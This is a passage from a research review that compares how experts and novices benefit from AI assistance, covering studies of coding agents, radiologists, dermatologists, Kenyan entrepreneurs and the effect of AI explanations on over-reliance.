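A controlled study can better separate the effect of expertise from the effect of how a session unfolds. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company do the same task while thinking aloud. The researchers had asked them beforehand about their experience and confidence in data science, and used the answers to class eight as experts and twelve as novices.

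Each participant had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, using a coding agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data didn't record who had left, as the written brief pointed out, so participants had to construct a substitute label. When the researchers tried the task beforehand with a single prompt, the agent built the label from the same columns it then used to make predictions. This is like marking people as leavers because they attend few meetings, then "predicting" who will leave from how many meetings they attend. The resulting model scores 90% or higher on accuracy, but the score is meaningless.

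Fifteen participants got as far as training a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed. Expertise offered little protection, as four of the six experts with a model had the flaw in theirs, compared with seven of the nine novices. Only two participants, both expert data scientists, showed in their answers afterwards that they had recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it.

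Experts did understand more of what they had made, averaging 51% on questions about their own model and data, compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them gave the work to several agents at once, chose not to look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before he could review the result.

Participants with high scores for understanding their work completed 30% of the required notebook on average, while those with low scores completed 76%. Two designers handed in complete notebooks but couldn't answer any of the questions about them. One expert data scientist answered every question but completed only an eighth of the notebook. Half of the novices produced a working program with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. An employer who saw only how much each person finished would probably think the novices did better.

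The time limit must account for some of this trade-off, because the company had given job applicants several days for the original version of the task. With a short deadline, most people can do little except accept what the AI gives them. Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2025), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, studied 36 students who used Google's Gemini to analyse data in a graduate course. Students with more technical experience had no clear advantage in exercises of about 15 minutes, but they did better on homework with ample time.

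The study of professionals is small, comes from one company, and relies on participants' ratings of their own expertise. Ma and colleagues present its results as hypotheses. The study supports the idea that experts understand AI-assisted work better than novices do, but it gives little reason to think that experts reliably produce better work.

### Working outside one's own field

If a user's knowledge limits what she can do with AI, it should help her less, and eventually not at all, as she moves further from her own field. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested this at the British trading firm IG Group. They asked 78 employees to plan and then write an article for the firm's website, and gave a randomly chosen group of them an AI tool. Planning meant outlining the structure, keywords and main points (Fortune, 2026). The employees were 12 web analysts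 who normally write these articles, 26 marketing specialists, and 40 technologists such as programmers and data scientists (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*).

Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports average grades on a scale from 1 to 5. Without AI, the regular writers scored 3.82 for their plans, and the marketing specialists and technologists scored about 3.0. With AI, all three groups scored between 4.05 and 4.18, so the gap nearly disappeared. For the articles, the writers scored 3.96 with AI and the marketing specialists 3.92. The technologists scored about 3.4 with AI, no better than technologists who wrote without it.

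Vendraminelli and colleagues call this limit the "GenAI wall". Many technologists pasted the AI's text into their articles because they couldn't tell which parts to keep. Their grade is therefore probably close to that of an unedited AI draft, as the formula predicts for a user who follows advice indiscriminately. The extra half a point is probably what editors who know the job can add.

The technologists probably still saved a lot of time, since writing took 22 minutes with AI and 87 minutes without it across all participants. The experiment is also weak evidence for amplifying in the strict sense, because the grades show that a gap remained but not that AI widened it. The group of regular writers was very small, and the researchers designed the experiment in 2024. A newer model that writes better first drafts would raise the grade of someone who only pastes the output.

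### Advice to Kenyan business owners

A trial in Kenya offers better evidence that AI can widen a gap, because it compares people who had the AI with similar people who did not. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 small business owners in 2023. They gave a random half an adviser based on GPT-4, which the owners could message on WhatsApp, and gave the other half standard business training guides.

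On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses started in the weaker half did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those in the stronger half may have done over 15% better. The evidence is stronger for the loss (p = 0.02) than for the gain (p = 0.09), after a correction for testing several effects at once.

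Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes the difference to which suggestions they chose. Weaker owners tended to adopt generic ideas, such as cutting prices and advertising more, while stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

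The figures in Otis and colleagues' appendix complicate this explanation. Among owners without the AI, 41% of the weaker group and 55% of the stronger group mentioned discounts or advertising when describing changes to their business. The AI raised the weaker group's share by about 12 points, bringing it close to the stronger group's 55%. Discounts and advertising are therefore unlikely to be bad for every business. Perhaps the weaker owners had less profit to give up, or discounted the wrong products.

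Otis and colleagues also say that judgment might matter more here than in earlier experiments because the suggestions vary in quality. If all the suggestions were good, or all were bad, it would make little difference which one an owner picked. When they vary, an owner who picks well can gain even if the average suggestion is worthless, and one who picks badly can end up worse off than with no advice. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*.

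Part of this burden arose because the researchers instructed the adviser to answer each question with three to five strategies, which left the owner to choose among them. An adviser that studied the firm's accounts and recommended one option would leave less to the owner's judgment, which could help or hurt the firm.

The trial also measured past revenue and profit, not knowledge of business. A shop may do well because of its location or its owner's savings, and a struggling business may suffer more from the same mistake because it has less money to cover the loss. Because the researchers assigned the AI at random, these differences don't undermine the finding that it affected the two groups differently, but they make it less certain that judgment is the reason.

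### Knowing the subject or knowing the tool

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, report evidence against the view that AI advice rewards those who already know the subject. They asked 179 students, mostly engineers, to teach themselves about large language models for at least three hours a day over three days. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except language models. All then sat an exam with one page of notes. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%.

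Students who were good at using AI gained significantly more from ChatGPT, but those with better grades or more prior knowledge did not. Anand and Idan define this skill as the ability to write precise prompts, check and filter the answers, and refine them through further exchanges. Students with little prior knowledge gained more than others, but only if they had this skill.

If the result holds generally, the gains from AI go to those who know the tool, whether or not they know the subject, but there are several reasons for caution. It is unclear how the researchers measured skill with AI, which the paper lists among the students' self-assessments but later describes as inferred from behaviour. The course was about language models, so students who were good at using them may already have known something about the subject. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine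 left the group with it, which could bias the comparison. The non-significant result for prior knowledge (p = 0.2) also doesn't show that prior knowledge had no effect.

Other studies have found evidence to the contrary. In the graduate course that Ma, Koedinger and Wu studied, technical experience predicted success on the homework, but students' familiarity with AI did not. In Kenya, Otis and colleagues did not detect larger gains among owners who had used ChatGPT at least weekly before the trial. Neither result refutes Anand and Idan, though, because familiarity and frequent use are poor measures of skill.

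Skill with AI also overlaps with knowledge of the subject. Anand and Idan's definition of that skill includes checking an AI's answers, which is hard to do without knowing something about the subject. In an exploratory analysis, they found that the students who knew least got no obvious extra benefit from ChatGPT. They suggest that these students didn't know enough to ask good questions or recognise an incomplete answer.

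One of their additional experiments supports this. Novices who received a roadmap of topics in a recommended order along with ChatGPT averaged 45%, compared with 38% for novices without the roadmap, and their scores varied less. The difference was only marginally significant, but the roadmap seemed to help the people who were worst at using AI the most. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The roadmap told novices what to ask about, which is the first of the things experts normally provide for themselves.

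### Whether the tool or the person supplies the judgment

*Who the Agent Rewards* (ZR Research, 2026) proposes a way to reconcile the levelling and amplifying effects of AI by asking who has to supply the judgment. Novices gain most when the tool supplies the judgment they lack, while people who know the subject gain most when the user has to decide what to do and recognise a bad result. An makes a similar distinction between routine and complex tasks.

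This explains much of the evidence. The customer-support tool had learned from top agents and could pass on what they did. At IG Group, the AI could give anybody a sound outline, but a good article needed an editor who knew the readers. The Kenyan AI adviser produced a list of options and left the hardest part, choosing among them, to the owner.

The explanation fits other results poorly. In the Munich study of brain scans, readers had to supply much of the judgment through their own descriptions, yet the least trained gained the most. Who gains depends on each person's room to improve as well as on who supplies the judgment.

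Another weakness of the explanation is that experts do not bring judgment to every task. Most of the experts who trained a model in Ma and colleagues' study missed the circular label, and some barely looked at what the agent had done. In the Claude Code data, experts did little better than intermediates, which suggests that knowledge beyond what a person needs to direct the agent adds little. At Alibaba, where the assistant could supply much of what a customer-service agent needed, the best agents got worse, whereas the explanation predicts only that they would gain little.

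This view's main weakness is that people often can't tell in advance whether the tool has the judgment a task requires, as in the BCG brand case. Most of Ma and colleagues' participants who trained a model accepted one that looked sound but wasn't. Who benefits also changes as AI improves. An agent that warned its user about the circular label would have helped novices and experts alike to avoid the error. Anthropic similarly says that if the advantage for experts shrank in its own data, this would suggest that models had begun to supply the judgment themselves. An employer would have to find out where a particular tool goes wrong before predicting who will benefit from it.

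## The view that experience predicts little and the AI's errors decide

Some researchers think seniority is a poor guide to who will gain from AI advice, though a hospital relies on it when it gives an AI tool only to its junior doctors. They argue that the effect of the advice depends mainly on whether the AI is right about the case at hand and on how well the user weighs its answer against her own. Two radiologists with the same job title and twenty years of practice each may weigh it very differently.

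Seniority could matter little even if experts and novices treat advice differently. If experts reject more of the AI's wrong answers than novices do, but also more of its right ones, the two differences may cancel out.

### A test with 140 radiologists

The strongest evidence for this view comes from chest X-rays. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who read a selection of 324 past cases. For each X-ray, they estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as pneumonia, a broken rib or any abnormality at all. The AI gave them only its own probabilities for the same findings.

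Most of the radiologists (107) worked for companies that read scans remotely. Each read 60 cases, a random half of them with the AI. The other 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group and read the same 60 cases both with and without the AI, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Five chest specialists gave their own probabilities for every case, and their average served as the correct answer. If the specialists averaged 95 and a radiologist answered 80, her error was 15 points. The AI's effect on a radiologist was how much it lowered her average error.

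This effect varied a lot between radiologists, from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 1.3. Their average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. When they judged whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from a gain of 5.6 points to a loss of 8.9.

Yu and colleagues then tried to predict who would gain. They asked the radiologists how long they had practised, whether they specialised in chest radiology and whether they had used AI tools before. None of the three answers predicted the AI's effect, and neither did a model that combined them. When the researchers split the radiologists by the AI's actual effect on them, one half gained 0.47 points on average and the other lost 0.36. When they split them by the combined model's predictions, the half expected to gain more gained 0.07 points and the other half gained 0.09.

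Those averages have wide margins of error, about 0.3 points either way. If the averages are independent, the true gain for the half predicted to gain more could be up to about 0.4 points larger than for the other half. That is about half the difference found with perfect hindsight, so the study rules out a strong link with experience but not a moderate one.

The average gain was tiny, even though the AI performed well. Four of the study's authors had earlier found that the AI was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, according to *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024). The radiologists used its advice but combined it badly with what they had seen for themselves.

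### How luck makes weak readers look like the biggest winners

Yu and colleagues also tested skill directly, using each radiologist's error without AI. These scores partly reflect luck, so a simple comparison would mislead. Suppose a group of radiologists all have a true average error of 10 points, and an AI helps none of them. On a test of 30 cases, some will score 8 and others 12 by luck. Both groups will average about 10 when they read again with the AI, so the "weak" readers will seem to have improved by 2 points and the "strong" ones to have worsened by 2.

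The problem arises because the same lucky or unlucky score counts twice, once as the measure of skill and once as the starting point for the gain. Yu and colleagues show what this does to a regression of the gain on the error without AI. In simplified notation, the slope it finds is

slope = (C + L) / (S + L)

where S is the variance in the radiologists' true errors, L is the variance due to luck, and C is the covariance between true error and true gain. If the AI helps everyone equally, C is zero and the slope should be zero too. The regression instead gives L/(S + L), the share of the variation in scores that comes from luck. If luck accounts for a quarter of the variation, each extra point of error will appear to bring an extra quarter of a point of gain.

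Yu and colleagues avoided this by judging a radiologist's skill from all her unaided cases except one, using the remaining case as the starting point for her gain, and repeating this for every case. They also corrected for the opposite problem, that a noisy measure of skill makes a real link look weaker than it is.

The method made a large difference. When the researchers used every case for both purposes, each extra point of error seemed to add about 0.3 points of gain, and the link was highly significant. When they separated the cases, weaker radiologists still seemed to gain slightly more, but the link was no longer significant. For three of the 15 findings, the link was significant until the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

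Radiologists who made smaller errors on their own generally made smaller errors with the AI too. A hospital that wants the most accurate readings would therefore still want its best radiologists to do them, even if it can't tell whose readings the AI will improve most.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

The AI's error was a much better predictor than anything about the radiologist. The table shows how the radiologists' average error changed with the gap between the AI's probability and the specialists' average.

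| AI's error in points | Change in radiologists' error with AI |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | 0.7 lower |
| 20–40 | 1.5 higher |
| 40–60 | 3.6 higher |
| 60–80 | 6.6 higher |
| Over 80 | 16.8 higher |

The largest errors were rare, with only 371 data points in the last row compared with 176,130 in the first. The direction of the AI's error also mattered. When the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, radiologists' error rose by 2.9 points, but when it was too low by the same amount, their error fell by 2.7. Perhaps radiologists working alone tend to overestimate the chance of disease, so an AI estimate that is too low still moves theirs in the right direction.

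These results don't prove that the AI's errors caused all of the harm. The X-rays on which the AI made its worst errors may have been unusual in other ways. The pattern was also reversed for pneumonia and one related finding, and it was unclear when Yu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC instead. A cleaner test would have doctors read the same cases with AIs of different accuracy, assigned at random.

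In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors, among others, to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Each doctor typed up to three diagnoses and then saw an AI's suggestion. The researchers randomly gave some doctors a real AI that was right 47% of the time, and gave the others a version in which they had replaced many of the wrong answers with right ones, raising its accuracy to 84%. They didn't tell the doctors how accurate their AI was, but showed them the correct diagnosis after every photograph.

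On the eight diseases that made up most of the test, the less accurate AI raised the share of cases in which the doctor's leading diagnosis was right from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary care doctors. The more accurate AI added about another 8 points. Whether primary care doctors using AI did better than dermatologists working alone therefore depended on the AI's accuracy. They were 5 points behind with the less accurate AI and 4 points ahead with the more accurate one.

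The doctors also seem to have noticed how accurate their AI was. On photographs where both versions made the same suggestion, dermatologists changed their list of diagnoses in 47% of cases with the more accurate AI and 40% with the less accurate one. For primary care doctors, the figures were 61% and 54%.

Two other results fit this view less well. When the AI was wrong, doctors' accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. One reason for the small drop is that most of their leading diagnoses were already wrong, so they had few right answers to give up. The position of a button also mattered about as much as the AI's accuracy. When the button for making the AI's suggestion the leading diagnosis was at the bottom of the list instead of the top, accuracy was 12 points lower among dermatologists and 7 points lower among primary care doctors.

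The results by skin tone show that doctors' training can matter even when the AI is equally accurate for all patients. Both versions did about as well on dark skin as on light skin. Without AI, both groups of doctors were less accurate on dark skin. The less accurate AI widened this gap by 5 points among primary care doctors but did not significantly widen it among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI prompts doctors to consider diseases they can't rule out, and that primary care doctors know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. If so, a clinic can't tell from an AI's overall accuracy which of its patients will benefit.

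### Counting the medical studies

In Jackson and colleagues' review of studies of clinicians, experts and non-experts gained about equally from AI in nine studies, non-experts gained more in six, and experts gained more in two. (The review gives the total as 16, although these numbers add up to 17.) Wrong advice had a more consistent effect, reducing clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies.

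This count supports the idea that seniority is an unreliable guide, but it can't show that seniority has no effect, because a study with few participants can miss a real difference. Six of the eight studies that found a difference favoured non-experts, which is some evidence of levelling. But if neither group had an advantage, a result at least that favourable to non-experts would still occur by chance about 14% of the time.

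Whether the gains in a study look similar can also depend on how researchers measure them. Jackson and colleagues count the study by Groh and colleagues among the nine that found similar gains, and both primary care doctors and dermatologists improved by 9 points on their leading diagnosis. Relative to their starting scores, however, primary care doctors improved by 69% and dermatologists by 33%. If a correct diagnosis anywhere on the doctor's list counts, primary care doctors gained 30 points and dermatologists 23, and each group made a little over a third fewer errors.

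Jackson and colleagues conclude that a clinician's expertise predicts how much AI advice she accepts more directly than it predicts how much she gains from it. Experts followed the AI less often than non-experts in five of the ten studies that examined this, and the other five found no clear relationship. Whether this caution helps depends on whether the expert or the AI is more accurate.

### Weaker and stronger readers of mammograms

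An older study suggests that a finding of "no effect" can hide opposite effects on different people. In the original experiment, 50 British professionals read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, both with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The software made no significant difference on average, and the researchers found no sign that it affected more and less able readers differently.

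Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013). They scored each reader's skill as the share of cancers she caught minus the share of healthy cases she wrongly recalled, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software. With the software, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, which is less than one extra cancer per reader on average. The six most skilled readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers, or about two fewer each.

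The software's mistakes may explain this. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. Skilled readers could catch some of the harder cancers alone, so their accuracy could fall further if they took unmarked areas to be healthy. If so, the harm depended on both the software's errors and the reader's skill.

This evidence is fragile, however. The researchers chose the dividing lines between readers and between cancers after seeing the results, and they identified the skilled readers from the same unaided readings they used as the baseline. Without the software, the six had caught 40% of the harder cancers and the others 29%. If the six were no better than the others and had just been lucky, their rate would have fallen by about 11 points anyway, which is most of the drop. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck had much influence, because readers' skill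 scores were only weakly related to the share of cancers they caught. But that relationship narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.08), so it is weak evidence for ruling out luck.

### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

The largest collection of experiments, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

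The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The type of participant made no significant difference, though participants ranged from doctors to students and online crowdworkers. Explaining the AI's answer or displaying its confidence made no significant difference either.

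Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, where the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Anyone who followed the AI indiscriminately would have scored between 73% and 81%, so these people must have been good at choosing when to follow it. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. They could have reached that score by following the AI in about 78% of disagreements, even if they couldn't tell right advice from wrong.

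Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. If so, skill matters a great deal, even though the type of participant does not. For example, a crowdworker can be better than an AI at recognising birds, and a doctor can be worse than an AI at reading a scan.

The same data look more like levelling if we measure how much people improved on their own performance. With the AI's help, people improved by 0.74 where the AI was better than they were, and by 0.46 where they were better than the AI. People weaker than the AI therefore improve more on what they could do alone, while stronger people add more to what the AI could do alone. The disagreement between the levelling and amplifying views may come partly from measuring these two different things.

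But the comparison is between experiments, so it can't show which individuals within a group gained most. It also pools different kinds of work. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing from fixed options, but slightly better, on average, when creating things such as text or images. The 34 results on creative work were too few to establish that gain, and most of the experiments predate the wide use of chatbots.

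### Knowing how good you are

If job titles don't predict who weighs advice well, another trait might, and Caplin and colleagues tested one such trait, calibration. They asked 732 Americans to estimate the probability that each person in 160 photographs of faces was over 21. A randomly chosen group saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers told participants that the AI was more accurate than the average participant but less accurate than the best.

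The researchers measured each person's accuracy and calibration on photographs judged without AI. Someone who was 80% confident on average but right 65% of the time had a calibration error of 15 points. The researchers then measured the AI's effect on other photographs by comparing people who had the AI with similar people who did not. Using different photographs kept luck in the first measurement from also affecting the second.

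Less accurate people gained more from the AI. Among equally accurate people, those who better judged their own accuracy (those with better calibration) gained more. Each standard deviation of calibration increased the AI's effect by 20%. But less accurate people also tended to be worse calibrated, so many of them missed some of the benefit. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the AI would have narrowed the gap between people nearly twice as much if everyone had known how accurate they were.

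This supports only part of the view that individual judgement matters more than expertise. How well people weighed the advice mattered, but so did their skill. The researchers didn't assign calibration, so it may partly reflect other traits, such as how carefully people worked. The participants also had no professional training, so confidence in the face task may be a poor guide to confidence in medicine.

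Professionals differ widely in how they treat AI advice in everyday work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted nearly all. Overall, they rejected 30% at first and 12% by the second year, so radiologists' habits with a tool can change a lot while their job title stays the same. The rejection rates alone don't show who used the software well, because some of the flagged clots were false alarms.

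### What would settle the disagreement

Skill may still affect who gains from AI advice, even if years of experience don't predict it. Yu and colleagues studied only radiologists, comparing those with up to six years of experience with those who had more. Most of the difference between a beginner and an expert may develop earlier, in medical school and residency. The face experiment covered the general public and found that less accurate people gained more. The imaging studies that found levelling also tended to include people with much less training, such as residents from other specialties.

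The claim that the AI's errors decide the outcome also answers a different question from the one about expertise. The AI's errors explain why the same radiologist gains on one case and loses on the next. They can't by themselves explain why two radiologists who read the same cases with the same AI gain different amounts. Yu and colleagues found large differences of that second kind and could not predict them. They advise hospitals to measure how each radiologist responds to a tool, on cases like those she will see, before deciding whether to give it to her. (Another option is to divide the cases between radiologist and AI.)

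A decisive experiment would recruit people from complete beginners to recognised experts and measure each person's skill and calibration on a separate set of cases. That set would need to be large, because even on about 230 yes-or-no cases, luck typically moves the score of someone who is right 70% of the time by 3 points. The researchers would then randomly assign people to work alone, with a more accurate AI, or with a less accurate one, and record their answers before and after any advice.

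If AI mainly levels differences in skill, gains should shrink steadily as skill rises, at least when the AI is good. If it mainly amplifies them, the most skilled should gain most, especially with the less accurate AI and on open-ended work where users must decide what to ask. If experience predicts little, years of service and measured skill should be weak predictors of who gains, while the AI's accuracy and the user's ability to tell right advice from wrong should be strong ones.

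The researchers should also repeat the whole test with the same people a few months later. Someone who gained a lot the first time might gain nothing the second time, even with an equally good AI. If that were common, employers could not predict who would benefit most, however much they knew about each person.

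## Who notices when the AI is wrong

If expertise protects people from an AI's mistakes, experts should abandon fewer correct answers than novices when the advice is wrong (a lower w in the formula). They should also still accept advice that corrects their own mistakes (a high r), since otherwise they may just be ignoring the AI. Many experiments measure only w or only r.

### How lay people judged moles

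The skin-diagnosis experiments of Xu and colleagues are the best-known evidence that experts catch errors that lay people miss. The researchers posted a preprint in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the published version's main figures, which match the preprint's.

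In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training read a short guide to the warning signs of melanoma and then judged 12 photographs of moles. The researchers randomly chose what each person saw: the AI's label and confidence alone, the label with a heat map of the areas that influenced it, the label with similar photographs, or the label with a short written explanation. They also randomly chose whether people answered before seeing the advice or saw it from the start.

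The classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, wrote the explanations. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the classifier's label and told it to explain the reasons for that diagnosis to a lay person, so the explanations supported the label even when it was wrong. They acknowledge that their instructions may also have made the explanations sound more confident.

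The table shows how the advice changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points. The last column is the AI accuracy at which gains and losses would cancel out if people kept behaving the same way.

| What people saw | AI right (10 moles) | AI wrong (2 moles) | Overall | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Label and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
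| Label and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Label and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

With written explanations, users gain 13.4 points when the AI is right and lose 21.1 points when it is wrong. The AI is right in 10 of 12 cases, so the overall gain is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1)/12, or about 7.7 points. Users would break even if the AI's accuracy were 21.1/34.5, or about 61%.

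Compared with the label alone, the written explanation increased the gain by a little over half and the loss by a little under half, so the break-even point hardly moved. People followed more of the AI's advice but became little or no better at choosing which advice to follow. With the explanation, they switched to right advice about 44% of the time and to wrong advice about 30% of the time, compared with about 28% and 21% with the label alone. These estimates assume that people working alone were as accurate on the moles the AI got wrong as on the others.

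Given the same numbers, written explanations are better on average than a bare label whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore include them.

The evidence that the explanations made the AI's errors more harmful is weaker. Compared with the label alone, the explanations led to a larger gain in accuracy when the AI was right and a larger loss when it was wrong, but neither difference was significant on its own (p = 0.18 and p = 0.11). Only the combined effect was significant. The gap between the accuracy changes when the AI was right and when it was wrong was 34.5 points with the explanation and 23.2 with the label alone (p = 0.03), and the margin of error on the difference runs from 1 to 22 points. The explanations therefore probably made people follow the AI more, but the extra harm could be small.

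Overall accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. The AI raised lay people's accuracy by 11 points on harmless moles but by only half a point on melanomas, a gain that could easily be chance. It mainly prevented false alarms. Falsely reassuring someone with melanoma could do far more harm than a false alarm, so an AI well above the break-even point could still be bad for patients.

### Whether the doctors were resilient

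The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph, in cases covering 34 skin conditions. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Its advice raised the accuracy of the doctors' leading diagnoses by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, accuracy hardly changed with any of the four kinds of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors benefited from good advice while resisting bad advice.

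But the doctors had little accuracy to lose, because working alone they ranked the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases. Lay people who saw written explanations gave up about 30% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. If the doctors had given up the same share, their accuracy would have fallen by about 3.5 percentage points.

Such a small fall is hard to detect with so few cases. About half of the doctors answered before seeing the AI, and it was wrong on two or three of each doctor's cases. Together, these doctors would have given about 20 correct first answers that the AI's wrong advice could have changed, or around five for each kind of explanation. The result could therefore mean that doctors resist bad advice or that they follow it as readily as lay people do.

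Accuracy scores also miss the error a doctor makes when she abandons her own wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis. She scores zero both times, although the second diagnosis might lead to a more dangerous treatment. Counting how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would measure resilience better, and on a task this hard it would use nearly all of the cases in which the AI was wrong.

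Because the mole task and the disease task weren't comparable, Xu and colleagues also gave the disease task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they got none of the cases right where the AI was wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students (p = 0.04), and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less.

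This comparison solves the problem of different tasks, but people who are better at the task are still less likely to be labelled "deferential". A doctor who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of missing both of two cases in which the AI is wrong, and so of being labelled deferential. For a student who ignores the AI and is right 8% of the time, the chance is 85%. This difference is about as large as the one the researchers found, even though neither person deferred to the AI. The researchers adjusted for knowledge of skin disease, but only at two broad levels, so doctors may still have been better at the task than students in the same category.

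*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, says that doctors' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". The preprint's estimates don't show a steady trend. People with 10 to 20 years of experience were 16 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years, but people with more than 20 years were only 3 points less likely, which was not significant. Scores on a short test of reasoning puzzles were a more reliable predictor, with each extra point associated with a 4.4-point fall in the likelihood of being deferential.

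It is also uncertain whether doctors did better with or without written explanations. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the label alone and by 17.7 with written explanations. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with only a prediction, but the difference was not significant, and the true effect of adding the explanation could be anywhere from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 4. Doctors' confidence was moderately correlated with whether they were right when they had explanations (0.49) but barely correlated without AI (0.08), which is some evidence that they used the explanations well.

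Doctors who saw the AI's advice before answering seemed less resilient. Among those who received written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when the advice came first. Each combination of explanation and order had only about 19 doctors, so this is a difference of three or four people. (Whether workplaces should make people answer first is a separate question, because final accuracy was about the same in both orders.)

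### Other tests of explanations

Several other experiments suggest that medical training doesn't reliably keep people from being misled by a plausible explanation. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays with different kinds of AI explanation. Explanations in words led them to rely too much on the AI. Combining words with a heat map was the most useful, but explanations did harm when their quality didn't match the quality of the advice, as when a correct diagnosis came with a mostly incorrect explanation.

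The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians used chest X-rays and an AI's ratings to find the cause of patients' breathing failure, and a random half also saw explanations of the ratings. Clinicians who saw the explanations could still be misled by a biased model, although the researchers had hoped the explanations would expose its faulty reasoning.

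Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, found that adding an explanation to the AI's advice raised 257 medical students' accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong. By these figures, explanations help on average if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in lay people. Some medical training doesn't seem enough to protect people from a convincing explanation of a wrong answer.

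*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital training answered 25 diagnostic questions. A third received no explanation, a third received correct explanations from an AI, and a third received plausible but misleading ones, which often used true premises to support a false conclusion. The misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it.

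According to EndoAI (2026), the students without explanations were right 21% of the time, and those with correct explanations 23%. Questions of this type usually have about five options, so the students were doing little better than guessing. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how most medical students would respond to AI, since most would use it for questions they know something about. But it does show that even people who are nearly guessing can become less accurate. Someone who is guessing will do worse than chance only if something steers her towards a wrong option.

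The benefit of correct explanations can also depend on expertise. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, marking the relevant area of the X-ray raised accuracy by 5.7 points among emergency and internal medicine doctors. Radiologists' gain of 3.4 points was not significant, possibly because their accuracy was already near the maximum. All the advice in that study was right, so the study can't show whether the marks helped doctors judge the advice or only made them more willing to accept it.

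### Experienced radiologists and wrong advice

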